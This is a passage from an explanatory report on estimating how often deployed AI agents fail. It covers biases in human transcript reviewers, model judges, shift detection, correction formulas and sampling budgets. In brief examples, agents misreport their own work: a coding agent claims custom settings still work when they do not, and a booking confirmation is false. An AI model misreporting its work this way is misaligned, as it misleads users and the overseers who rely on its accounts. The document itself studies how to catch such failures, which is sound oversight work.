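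People also report errors that aren't there. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), experts rechecked passages that annotators had marked as wrong and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that annotators marked a statement as false when they couldn't quickly find the supporting fact in a long source. A transcript reviewer could make the same mistake by flagging a purchase as unauthorized when the user consented to it a hundred steps earlier.

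### Do summaries and highlights help?

Diagrams of an agent's steps can make transcripts faster to read, but the evidence that they help people catch more errors is mixed. In *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), 20 people answered multiple-choice questions about excerpts from coding sessions. They got 95% right in an average of 44 seconds with a diagram, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the ordinary log. But each question told them what to look for, and an auditor usually doesn't know whether a transcript contains a failure.

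Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave people a more realistic task, judging whether the agent's final answer was correct. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's process, recognising only 39% of wrong answers. Several accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable. With a checklist of requirements and assumptions, participants recognised 65% of wrong answers, though each display came with different tasks.

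The researchers then built the checklist into a new interface and compared it with the original one. Accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the old one, a difference that could easily be chance. The published averages imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, and that the whole gain came from no longer rejecting correct ones. When participants accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the original.

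Condensed transcripts seem to help model reviewers too. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had models review 339 pieces of agent-written code. The models found 23.0% of the known problems from the code changes alone, 25.9% with the full transcript and 30.4% with a map that linked claims to evidence. In one case, the coding agent had written that users' custom settings would still work, but the reviewing model tested them and found that they didn't.

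Estes and colleagues recommend that summaries cite the step behind every item and separate what the agent claims from what its tools returned. This would help a reviewer catch a false booking confirmation, but they have not yet tested the idea on people.

### What happens when failures are rare

The sampling rule determines how often a reviewer sees a failure. At the invented company after the shift, failures make up 0.72% of a simple random sample, 4.2% of the sample with 159 flagged and 841 unflagged transcripts, and 25% of the alert queue if recall stays at 70%. Experiments in other fields suggest that how often reviewers see failures affects their judgement.

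People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the experiment that first showed it, in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

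*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People were about as good at telling targets from other items when targets were rare as when they were common, but they needed more evidence before reporting a rare one. This shift was large, about 1.8 standard deviations, although small studies with striking results may have inflated the estimate. Immediate feedback made the shift larger, probably because people kept hearing that "no target" was right.

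Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of failures and wrongly marks 10% of the other transcripts as failures. If the reviewer became stricter about what counts as a failure, raising the threshold by half a standard deviation in the standard model of such decisions, misses would increase from 10% to 22% and false alarms would fall from 10% to 4%, even though the reviewer's ability to tell the two kinds of transcript apart had not changed.

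In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. They linked most misses of the rare targets to lapses of attention.

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily help. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When these made up 10% of the images, individuals missed 51.1% of them, and a majority vote of seven missed even more. If each person recognises a target with probability p, independently of the others, a majority of three does so with probability

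p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

which is lower than p whenever p is below 50%.

### When reviewers widen the category

Rarity can also have the opposite effect. In an experiment by Levari and colleagues, people saw one dot at a time, in a colour between blue and purple, and judged whether it was blue. Half the dots were blue at first, and then blue dots became rarer. Without feedback, people began to call more of the ambiguous dots blue. The same happened when people judged whether faces were threatening or research proposals were unethical. Psychologists call this prevalence-induced concept change.

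*Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 2025) tested both effects with novices and medical experts. Participants saw each cell image for two seconds, and the share of cancerous cells fell from 50% to 20%. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report cancer, though the change was smaller among experts. Without feedback, neither group's threshold changed reliably. Lyu and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that concept change is most likely when people get no feedback, don't know how common the target is and have no clear standard.

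These results apply only partly to transcripts. Most of the experiments used images that people could judge in seconds, and Caruso and colleagues found few experiments in which targets appeared in fewer than 1% of cases. Transcript reviewers rarely get immediate feedback, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect. But Lyu and colleagues note that the effect can occur without feedback if people know that targets are rare, and reviewers of a random sample soon learn this. Concept change is a greater risk when a rule is vague, such as one requiring "adequate" consent. After engineers fix the obvious violations, reviewers might start marking milder cases as violations, and the measured failure rate would then fall less than the true rate.

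Either effect could distort a comparison between two weeks. Suppose reviewers at the invented company recognise 70% of failures before the shift and 80% after it because failures have become more common. If they raise no false alarms, the measured rate would rise 2.9-fold, from 0.20% to 0.58%, while the true rate rises 2.6-fold.

Changing the sampling rule could also have a lasting effect on reviewers. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, people who had received feedback on a set with few diseased cases stayed more cautious about reporting disease in the next set. Reviewers who move from random transcripts to the alert queue might likewise stay more cautious about reporting problems, which is another reason to mix the two kinds of transcript.

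The most practical remedy is to add cases with known answers. Epping and colleagues tested this on a medical labelling platform where 20% of the unlabelled images showed cancerous cells. Workers also labelled images with known answers and received feedback on them. They missed fewer cancerous cells in the unlabelled images when 50% of the known images showed cancerous cells instead of 20%. Asking for a probability instead of a yes or no also helped, as did using the known images to correct the crowd's overly low probabilities.

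To help reviewers miss fewer failures, an agent company could plant old failures among the transcripts it sends them and leave the planted ones out of the estimate. But reviewers may then also flag more transcripts that contain no failure. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, one research group tried seven ways of reducing misses in visual search. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and they also led people to report more targets that weren't there.

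### How false alarms distort a rare failure rate

Let R be the true failure rate and c the share of real failures that reviewers recognise. Let f be the false positive rate, meaning the share of transcripts without a failure that reviewers wrongly mark as failures. The measured rate M is then

M = c × R + f × (1 − R)

Dobi and colleagues use this equation for model labels at Pinterest, but it applies equally to human reviewers. Suppose one session in a thousand is a failure, and reviewers recognise every failure but also mark one in a thousand of the other sessions as failures. Among 1,000,000 sessions, they would mark 1,000 real failures and 999 sessions that did not fail. The measured rate would be about 0.2%, roughly double the true rate, and about half of the failures they marked would be false positives.

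If reviewers missed 10% of the failures, the measured rate would be 0.19%, which is only slightly too low. Missed failures can lower the estimate by no more than the share missed. False alarms have no such limit, because they come from the far larger number of sessions that went well.

With c at 90% and f at 0.1%, the invented company would measure 0.35% before the shift and 0.75% after it, compared with true rates of 0.28% and 0.72%. The later figure is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out.

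The Rogan–Gladen correction, which comes from disease screening, solves the equation for the true rate:

R = (M − f) / (c − f)

Here the formula gives (0.75% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 0.72%. Amazon's team used the same formula to correct a classifier's counts. In both cases, the accuracy of the result depends on the accuracy of the error rates. If reviewers find no failures in a sample, the formula gives a negative failure rate.

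Uncertainty about f is usually more harmful than uncertainty about c. If the team estimates the three quantities independently, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[Var(M) + R² × Var(c) + (1 − R)² × Var(f)] / (c − f)²

When R is small, the factor R² makes the term for c almost zero, while the term for f stays nearly the same size. If experts checked reviewers' verdicts on 50 known failures and 1,000 transcripts without failures, the standard error after the shift would rise from 0.27 to about 0.32 points. Dividing by c − f adds about 0.03 points, uncertainty about f adds about 0.02, and uncertainty about c adds almost nothing. If experts checked 500 transcripts without failures and found no false alarms, f could still be as high as 0.6% by the rule of three, which is nearly as large as the failure rate.

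Pinterest therefore monitors both error rates and applies the correction only when the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the bias becomes large enough to look like a real trend.

### Second readings after a shift

A reviewer's error rates are averages over the kinds of session they read, so these rates can change with the traffic even if the reviewer judges each kind as accurately as before. Suppose the invented company's reviewers recognise 95% of coding failures, 90% of purchasing failures and only 60% of customer support failures, because they don't yet know the refund policy well. Their overall recognition rate would fall from 93% to 78% after the shift. If they raised no false alarms, they would measure a failure rate of 0.56%. Correcting this with the old recognition rate would give 0.61%, which is still below the true rate of 0.72% that the new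 recognition rate would give.

False alarms can change too. If the same reviewers wrongly marked 1% of the 97,000 support sessions that went well, the week's estimate would include 970 false failures.

Dobi and colleagues measure current error rates by drawing second readings from the same probability sample as the daily estimate and applying the same weights. A convenient set of old or well-known cases would give the wrong rates if high-risk items are harder to judge. An agent company can do this by randomly choosing some of the week's reviewed transcripts for a more experienced reader to judge again. If a transcript had inclusion probability π and then probability q of a second reading, its second verdict gets a weight of 1/(π × q).

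The second reader shouldn't see the first verdict. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, annotators also worked without seeing the model judge's labels. The study drew their events with known probabilities from groups based partly on how harmful the judge had rated the original error.

The plan that takes the least work is to reread every transcript marked as a failure and a random tenth of the rest. With c at 90%, f at 0.1% and the monitor's recall at 70%, the experienced reader would reread about 39 marked transcripts and 96 others from the invented company's sample of 159 flagged and 841 unflagged transcripts. This rereading can remove nearly all the false alarms.

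Missed failures are harder to count. A single failure found among the reread unflagged transcripts would represent about 11,650 sessions, more than all the failures in the week. Rereading every flagged transcript that reviewers cleared would give a steadier estimate, since about four of the roughly 123 are missed failures, but failures that the monitor does not flag may also be harder for people to recognise.

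When Pinterest's measured violation rate jumps, its team relabels the same items and sends the violations that most affect the estimate to policy experts before accepting the change. If the labels were wrong, the team updates the error rates and corrects the estimates for the affected days. After a traffic shift, an agent company could use the same checks to tell whether a higher failure rate comes from the agent or from reviewers unfamiliar with the new work.

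### Models as first readers

Pinterest leaves most labelling to models, which cuts the cost per label by about 95%. Before it publishes a new measure, the model's results must be close enough to the majority verdict of three people. Dobi and colleagues also compared labels from models and from people with experts' labels in two policy areas. The table shows each result as a difference, in percentage points, from that of a single trained reviewer who was not an expert. Recall is the share of violations that the labeller recognised.

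| Labeller | Recall, area A | False positive rate, area A | Recall, area B | False positive rate, area B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of three people | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | −8.0 | −2.7 | −7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 | +8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 | −4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three models | −5.0 | −2.7 | −0.4 | +0.6 |

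The majority vote of three models came close to a single human reviewer overall, but three people did better. Individual models differed so much that switching models could make the failure rate appear to change. Newer models have since replaced these, which is another reason to repeat the comparison at every update.

The false positive rates from this test can't go directly into the Rogan–Gladen formula. In area A, some models had false positive rates 2.7 points lower than the single reviewer's, so that reviewer must have wrongly flagged at least 2.7% of the harmless items. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber real failures at the invented company. The test set probably had more borderline cases than ordinary traffic, so only second readings of current traffic can give the right rate. Pinterest has people check a random part of each day's sample for this reason.

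Agent transcripts are harder to judge than single posts. In *Beyond Final Answers*, a model marked 92% of the transcripts in which people found false or unsupported claims by the agent, and people confirmed 80% of those it marked. Its labels for errors of logic and reference agreed only slightly with people's. The 80% would fall if failures were rarer. For example, if a model caught 92% of the invented company's failures after the shift and wrongly marked 1% of the other sessions, only about 40% of the transcripts it marked would contain failures.

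A model can still save reading time by finding the relevant passages. Failed transcripts in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Claude Opus 4.6 suggested where each error was, and a person checked every suggestion against the transcript. This works for transcripts already known to have failed, but a reviewer who checks only the suggested passages will miss failures elsewhere.

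In *Failure as a Process* (2026), the same model drafted the annotations, and two people then read each failed transcript in full. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.78 to 0.94, but seeing the same draft may have made them agree more. Zhang and colleagues used a different model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, only to summarise what happened at each stage, without identifying the cause of the failure. People had to support their verdicts with evidence from the original record.

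That division of work suits an audit after a traffic shift. A model can summarise long sessions and compare the agent's claims with the tool results, but people should decide how unclear rules apply to the new work. They should also read a random share of the transcripts the model clears, without seeing its verdict, because the model's old error rates may not hold for customer support.

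## How can a team tell that traffic has shifted?

The invented company could notice the customer support traffic without a statistical test, because its logs would show 100,000 sessions a week using, for example, a refund tool that no session had used before. A team can also count new customers, languages and kinds of task, and track the distribution of monitor scores, without reading any transcripts. It can tell from these figures that the traffic has changed, but not whether the agent now fails more often.

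*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a literature review, found that monitoring relies heavily on indirect signs like these. The sources it reviewed often covered changes in a model's inputs and predictions, but only two tracked whether the same inputs still led to the same outcomes.

### Testing for a change in shares

A chi-squared test compares the mix of sessions in two periods. For each kind of session in each period, the team calculates the count it would expect if the mix had stayed the same, then adds up

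X² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose the invented company takes 1,000 sessions from before the shift and 1,000 from after. The first set contains 900 coding, 100 purchasing and 0 support sessions, and the second contains 600, 300 and 100. If the mix had not changed, we would expect 750 coding, 200 purchasing and 50 support sessions in each set. These counts give an X² of 260, which is above 5.99, the threshold for significance at the 5% level with three kinds of session.

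With a million sessions a week, the test is too sensitive. If coding fell from 90% to 89.9% of sessions and purchasing rose from 10% to 10.1%, X² would be 5.5, above the threshold of 3.84 for two kinds of session, yet the change would add only eight failures to the usual 2,800. The test also assumes that sessions are independent, so one customer's busy week can trigger it. A team would do better to check whether a share has moved more than it does between ordinary weeks.

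The test can't detect a change inside a group. If purchasing customers switched from office supplies to flights, each group's share would stay the same.

Monitor scores can reveal some of these hidden changes. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compared ways of detecting many kinds of simulated shift in two sets of small images. The best method overall compared the full set of scores that an existing classifier gave to old and new images. With 10,000 new images, it detected 79% of the shifts, whereas a test on the classifier's final labels detected 57%. The invented company's monitor flags 2% of sessions in both periods, so a test on its flags would find no change. A test on its full scores might find one, but not if support sessions get the same low scores as coding sessions.

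### Comparing the text of sessions

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings end up close together. To compare two weeks, a team can embed a sample of requests from each and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity within the old week + average similarity within the new week − 2 × average similarity between the weeks

If the two weeks are alike, requests from different weeks are about as similar as requests from the same week, and the result is close to zero. To find out how large the result could be by chance, the team shuffles the requests between the two weeks many times and recalculates it each time.

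Small groups are hard to detect this way. If a new group makes up a share g of the traffic and the rest stays the same, MMD² is g² times what it would be if all the traffic came from that group. A group with 10% of sessions therefore produces a hundredth of that value, and one with 1% produces a ten-thousandth. Since the noise in the estimate is roughly inversely proportional to the sample size, a group a tenth as large takes about a hundred times as many sessions to detect.

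Rabanser and colleagues saw this weakness in their experiments. With 1,000 new images, their best version of the test detected 78% of the shifts that affected every image but only 44% of those that affected a tenth of the images. Customer support makes up a tenth of the invented company's traffic, and counting calls to the refund tool would reveal that traffic much sooner than the test would.

They also trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. It works poorly with 100 cases or fewer, but people can see what is new by looking at the cases it most confidently labels as new. Reviewers could read those sessions to look for unfamiliar failures, though the failure rate among them would not be a valid estimate for all traffic.

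### Large shifts can be harmless

In one test in *Failing Loudly*, the old images showed objects from one side and the new images showed them from the other. The methods detected the change, but the image classifier was just as accurate as before.

In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied real requests to OpenAI's chat models. They trained small language models on requests from one period, user group or place and tested them on requests from another. A model judge compared each answer with one from a model trained on the same kind of requests as the test. They measured the similarity between sets of requests with MAUVE, a score based on embeddings that runs from 0 to 1. Pairs of randomly chosen sets scored 0.96 on average.

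| What differed between training and test | Similarity of requests | Lost to the matched model | Beat the matched model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The change of user group shifted the embeddings least, yet models lost about twice as often after it as after a change of time. The size of a shift in embeddings is therefore a poor guide to its harm. The loss rates aren't failure rates, though, because an acceptable answer can still lose to a better one.

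In a small set of examples that Seegmiller and Preum read, later requests tended to be longer and to contain more formatting instructions. Such changes in style might trigger an alarm from an embedding test when users have become more practised, even if they want the same work done.

A small new group can cause a disproportionate share of failures. At the invented company, a group with 0.5% of sessions and a 30% failure rate would add 1,500 failures a week, which is more than half the weekly total before the shift.

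### Estimating the failure rate without new labels

Several methods use old labels or a model's own outputs to estimate performance on new data. Each avoids human review by assuming that something has stayed the same.

Importance weighting reuses old reviews, counting each one more or less according to how common that kind of session has become. After the shift, the invented company would give an old coding review a weight of 0.60/0.90, or 0.67, and an old purchasing review a weight of 0.30/0.10, or 3. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that this method assumes sessions with the same features still have the same chance of failure. It also needs old examples of every kind of session. Customer support has none, so calculating its weight would require dividing 0.10 by zero. Leaving out customer support gives an estimate of 0.47% instead of 0.72%.

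The method can also fail when old and new cases look alike. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) used results on competition maths problems to predict how well GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, would do on altered versions. Its standard estimate, which combined importance weights with a model that predicted errors, was too optimistic when the alterations changed only surface details, such as the numbers, and more so when they changed the logic. Most of the text representations it tested hardly distinguished the original problems from those with altered logic, so the weights couldn't correct for the difference.

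Lin and colleagues propose adding a margin for the missing information:

largest error = ρ × C_Y × C_D × σ × ν

A team can use its data to calculate σ, which measures how badly the error model predicts, and ν, which measures how uneven the weights are. The other three values describe how strongly the missing information affects the result, and a team without new labels has to guess them from similar cases. In the maths test, the researchers increased these values until the worst case matched GPT-4.1's true score, so the test doesn't show that a team could have chosen the right margin in advance.

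Another method estimates the failure rate by averaging a model's predicted probabilities of failure, which works if those probabilities are still accurate on the new traffic. Before the shift, 9.8% of the invented company's flagged sessions and 0.086% of its unflagged ones are failures. If the company applied those probabilities after the shift, it would again estimate a failure rate of 0.28%, because the monitor still flags 2% of sessions.

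*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) argues that a model's biases grow under a shift, and reports that combining its predictions with an outside model's gives better performance estimates. Such methods assume that the models don't make the same mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested a simpler kind of agreement, among 50 answers from the same model to each question. On graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1 gave its most common answer 89% of the time on average, but that answer was right only 48% of the time. Even when at least 80% of its answers agreed, the shared answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check with Claude models found that they often chose the same wrong answers as OpenAI's models.

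The Rogan–Gladen correction is safer if only the proportion of failures changes, while failures and successes each look the same as before. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) defines this as label shift. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also assumes that a judge's errors depend only on the true label. Customer support traffic breaks this assumption if its failures are harder for the monitor to recognise.

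*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction can go badly wrong when the judge's error rates differ between models. The formula divides by c − f, the judge's recall minus its false positive rate, so a small difference magnifies any mistake in those rates. For one judge marking biology answers, this difference was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one such comparison, using the same error rates for both models led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better.

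Cao found two persistent errors in predictions about coding agents. Both remained even after a correction that used the agents' actual success rates, which a company would not know.

No correction can help if the monitor flags nothing, and a steady count of zero alerts may mean only that the monitor doesn't check for the problem. In *Catching One in Five*, an automated check passed all 100 test conversations with an ordering agent, but people later confirmed 23 defects in them. The check looked only for technical failures, such as a missing reply, and violations of fixed rules, and it never used the model judge's quality scores. In a larger set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed every one.

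### Was it the mix or the agent?

Kitagawa's formula can separate the two, but it needs each group's failure rate in both periods, and customer support has no rate for the earlier period. The split given at the start was based on the assumption that support sessions would also have failed 3% of the time before the shift, which nobody could have checked.

A team can avoid that assumption by handling the new group separately. Let g be the new group's share, r its failure rate, R the overall failure rate before the shift, R′ the overall rate after it, and Q the later failure rate of all the old groups together. Then

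R′ − R = (Q − R) + g × (r − Q)

The first part compares only the old work across the two periods, so the team can rescale the later shares to add up to 100% and then apply Kitagawa's formula. The second part is how much the new group raises the overall rate above the old work's rate. At the invented company, Q is 0.47%, so support adds 0.1 × (3% − 0.47%), or 0.25 percentage points. The last column of the table shows a variation in which the coding agent also gets worse.

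| Source of the rise, in percentage points | Invented company | If coding's failure rate also doubled to 0.4% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Less coding and more purchasing | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Changed failure rates in coding and purchasing | 0 | 0.16 |
| Arrival of customer support | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.44 | 0.56 |

A team can get the shares from the logs, but people still have to read support transcripts to estimate the failure rate r. If they find three failures in 100 transcripts, the exact interval for r is 0.6% to 8.5%, and support's contribution could be from 0.02 to 0.80 percentage points.

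One week of reviews would not reveal the doubled failure rate in coding either, because proportional samples would contain on average 1.8 coding failures before the shift and 2.4 after it. The team would need to combine several weeks of reviews or read more coding transcripts before blaming the agent.

### Why weekly checks cause false alarms

An ordinary 95% interval has a 5% chance of error each time a team uses it. If the failure rate never changed and the team tested each week's new sample against a known baseline, it would have a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Testing the running total each week instead lowers that chance to about one in three, because successive totals share most of their data.

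A confidence sequence is a series of intervals that, with a set probability such as 95%, all contain the true value. A team can check it every day and stop at any time without raising the risk of error.

A team can build a confidence sequence using imaginary bets. To test the claim that the failure rate is at most 0.28%, the team starts with a stake of 1 and bets on a higher rate. If it bets on 0.72%, each failure multiplies the stake by 0.72/0.28, or 2.57, and each transcript without a failure multiplies it by 99.28/99.72, or 0.9956. If the claim is true, the bets don't make money on average, and the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The team can therefore raise an alarm if the stake reaches 20.

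If 1,000 random transcripts contain seven failures, the stake rises to about 9. A second week with the same result would raise it to about 85 and set off the alarm. If the first week had three failures instead, the stake would fall to about 0.2. To get a full confidence sequence, the team bets against every possible failure rate and keeps the rates for which the stake has never reached 20.

But quiet weeks use up the stake. After ten typical weeks at the old failure rate, the test would need about nine at the new rate to raise an alarm. A team that knows when a new product will launch should start a new bet that day.

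Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) combine a confidence sequence with prediction-powered inference in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. Their monitor raises an alarm when the average error since deployment is clearly above the original error plus a set tolerance. They tested it on a small question-answering model, with one human-labelled case and 15 unlabelled ones at each step, and added harder questions from step 200. The true average error passed that limit at step 280. Their monitor raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 for a method using only the human labels.

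That is a modest gain, and the tests allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, far more than most teams would accept. In a separate test on images, a method that used no human labels raised no alarm during the experiment. Zhang and colleagues point out that such methods need hard-to-check assumptions about how well calibrated the model is.

### Audits that stop when they know enough

Financial auditors face a similar problem when they use AI to predict which records are wrong, because they don't know how accurate the system will be for a new company or year. *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts an idea from election auditing. The auditor chooses an acceptable risk of error and a required accuracy, then checks transactions one at a time until the estimate is accurate enough.

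1. A computer picks an unchecked transaction at random, with a probability proportional to its recorded value. If the AI predictions are known to be accurate, it can use the value times the predicted share that is wrong.

2. The auditor finds what fraction of the transaction is misstated. The method weights this fraction by the transaction's share of the total recorded value, divided by its chance of selection on that draw.

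3. The result updates a bet against each possible value of the total misstatement. Any value whose stake reaches one divided by the acceptable risk drops out.

4. The method also removes values that are impossible. If the auditor has checked $600,000 of a $1 million ledger and found $20,000 of errors, the total error must be between $20,000 and $420,000.

5. The audit stops when the remaining range is narrower than the required accuracy.

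Shekhar and colleagues tested this only in simulations. With a 5% risk and a required range of five percentage points, sampling transactions by value needed fewer checks than giving each an equal chance of selection. Without step 4, equal-chance sampling usually had to check the whole ledger. Predictions within 10% of the true misstatement reduced the number of checks further.

When the quality of the predictions was unknown, the method still sampled transactions by value and used the predictions only to reduce noise in the estimate. It used the checked transactions to set how much to rely on the predictions. In simulated ledgers of 200 transactions, good predictions saved many checks, and the method gave poor predictions little influence.

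These savings don't carry over directly to agent transcripts. A range five percentage points wide can't distinguish 0.28% from 0.72%, and reading 1,000 of a million sessions rules out almost nothing by logic alone.

The stopping rule is more useful for a new group with a high failure rate. Suppose the invented company reads support transcripts in random order and bets on a failure rate of 3% against the old overall rate of 0.28%. Two failures among the first 60 transcripts would be enough to conclude that support fails more often than the old traffic did. At support's true failure rate, the first 60 transcripts would include at least two failures slightly more than half the time.

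## How should a fixed budget be divided after a shift?

The best transcripts for finding failures, such as those in the alert queue, are not the best for measuring how often failures happen. *Clip-OGD* (2023) calls two similar goals "incompatible" in experiments that compare treatments. An algorithm that learns to give nearly everyone the better treatment leaves too few people on the other one for a precise comparison. That result applies to algorithms that pursue one goal almost to the limit, but a study of American tax audits found that giving up a little of one goal can sometimes achieve much more of the other.

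### One set of tax audits for two jobs

The US Internal Revenue Service audits about 15,000 tax returns a year, chosen by stratified random sampling, to estimate how much tax people fail to report. It audits others because they look likely to owe money. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether a single set of audits could serve both purposes (*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, 2023).

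The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014, whose results they already knew, and treated the audited returns as the whole population. Each year, every method chose 600 returns from more than 10,000. A model used 500 items from each return to predict how much extra tax an audit would find. Most audits take about a year to finish, so the researchers delayed the results by a year. The choices for 2008, for example, could draw only on results from 2006, and every method had to choose at random in the first two years. The researchers ran the whole test on 20 different subsets of the data.

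| Method | Extra tax found | Average error of the estimate | Spread of single estimates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest predicted sums | $43.6M | 16.4% | 8.8 points |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring revenue | $41.5M | 0.4% | 31.0 points |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, favouring precision | $40.5M | 0.6% | 24.5 points |
| 90% highest sums, 10% random (estimate from the model) | $41.3M | 6.1% | 7.5 points |
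| 90% highest sums, 10% random (estimate from the random part) | $41.3M | 4.3% | 37.4 points |
| All random | $12.7M | 1.5% | 14.7 points |

Choosing the returns with the highest predicted sums found the most tax, but the resulting estimate for the whole population was off by 16.4% on average. That estimate came from a model trained mostly on returns selected using its own predictions. Adaptive Bin Sampling, the researchers' own method, found 95% as much tax, with an average error of 0.4%. It also found more than three times as much tax as random selection.

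Its drawback is that single estimates varied about twice as much as under random selection. In a typical year, the revenue-favouring version missed the true figure by 34%, compared with 21.5% for the biased estimate from the highest predicted sums. Anyone who needed a figure for only one year would have done better with the biased method. But averaging several periods reduces chance errors without removing bias, and a model's bias can also change by an unknown amount when the traffic changes.

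Henderson and colleagues name content moderation as another use for their method, and transcript audits are similar. The savings would probably be smaller for an agent company, though. The 600 tax audits covered roughly 5% of the returns, and about half led to a correction of $200 or more. At the invented company, reviewers read a far smaller share of the transcripts and find problems in a far smaller share of those they read.

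### How Adaptive Bin Sampling works

The version that favoured revenue went through these steps each year.

1. The model predicts how much extra tax an audit of each return would find.

2. The 480 returns with the highest predictions, 80% of the budget, go straight to audit.

3. Every return gets a weight that rises steeply with its prediction:

   weight = exp(α × prediction)

With α at 5 and predictions scaled from 0 to 1, the return with the highest prediction has about 150 times the weight of the one with the lowest. Lowering α brings the method closer to random sampling.

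4. The program sorts returns with similar weights into bins. It gives each bin a chance of selection equal to its average weight divided by the sum of all the bins' averages, and raises any chance that falls below a set minimum.

5. For each of the other 120 audits, it draws a bin using these chances and then picks a return at random within the bin.

6. The inclusion probability of a return in a bin is

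   π = number of draws × chance of the bin / number of returns in the bin

If a bin of 3,000 returns has a 10% chance of being picked, π is 120 × 0.1 / 3,000, or 0.4%, so each audited return from it counts as 250. The 480 returns that were certain to be picked count once each.

7. When the results arrive, the model trains on them for later years.

The delay doesn't bias the estimate for a year, which uses only that year's audits, but it does affect which returns are chosen. If people invented a new way to evade tax in 2008, the model could not have learned about it from the 2006 results, and only the random draws could be relied on to include some returns that used it. An agent company gets its verdicts within days, but its monitor also can't learn about new problems until someone retrains it on the new traffic.

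Bins have two drawbacks. Every return in a bin has the same chance of being drawn, and each bin must hold at least as many returns as the program draws. *Entropy Regularization for Population Estimation* (Chugg, Henderson and colleagues) therefore gives every item its own probability, which again rises exponentially with the item's prediction. On four public datasets, this method mostly found more of the target for the same variance in the population estimate.

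### How much must stay random?

Henderson and colleagues were surprised that picking the highest predicted sums worked so well for finding unpaid tax. They suspected that model errors and year-to-year changes had varied the model's choices enough for it to keep learning, and they warned that this might not happen in a larger population.

A simulation of Covid testing shows how such a method can fail. In *Reconciling Risk Allocation and Prevalence Estimation in Public Health Using Batched Bandits*, Chugg and Ho (2021) divided a limited number of tests among areas where the disease spread at different speeds. Sending 99% of the tests to the areas with the highest known infection rates and 1% to random areas usually led to more cases than fully random testing, apparently because it missed outbreaks in new places. Sending 10% at random worked better, and when there were many areas, algorithms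 that kept returning to uncertain areas worked better still. All the rules gave less weight to older results. With inverse-probability weighting, Chugg and Ho could also estimate the overall infection rate without bias, though the estimates varied widely when tests were few.

The simulation assumed that tests were always accurate, and its percentages can't be applied directly to transcripts. But for the agent company, customer support is like an outbreak in a new area, and a random sample of just ten transcripts a week would include only one support session on average.

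### A pilot in each group, then the rest

Neyman allocation gives more reviews to groups whose results vary more, but after a shift nobody knows how much the results vary. A common solution is for reviewers to read a small pilot sample from every group first, then use most of the remaining reviews on the groups where the pilot results varied or included serious harm.

Yamin (2026), in *When and How to Pilot*, suggests using about n^(2/3) of a total budget of n observations for the pilot, or 100 observations out of 1,000. Yamin studies experiments with a treatment and a control group, but transcript sampling has the same problem. If all the pilot results in a group are identical, the group's estimated variance is zero, and Neyman's formula, applied literally, gives it no further observations.

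This would happen often at the invented company. Suppose reviewers read 33 transcripts from each of the three groups. In about 25% of pilots they would find no failures, and in another 43% they would find failures only in customer support. In the second case, the formula would assign all 901 remaining reviews to support. The company would then estimate that coding and purchasing never fail, and would put the overall failure rate at about 0.30% instead of 0.72%.

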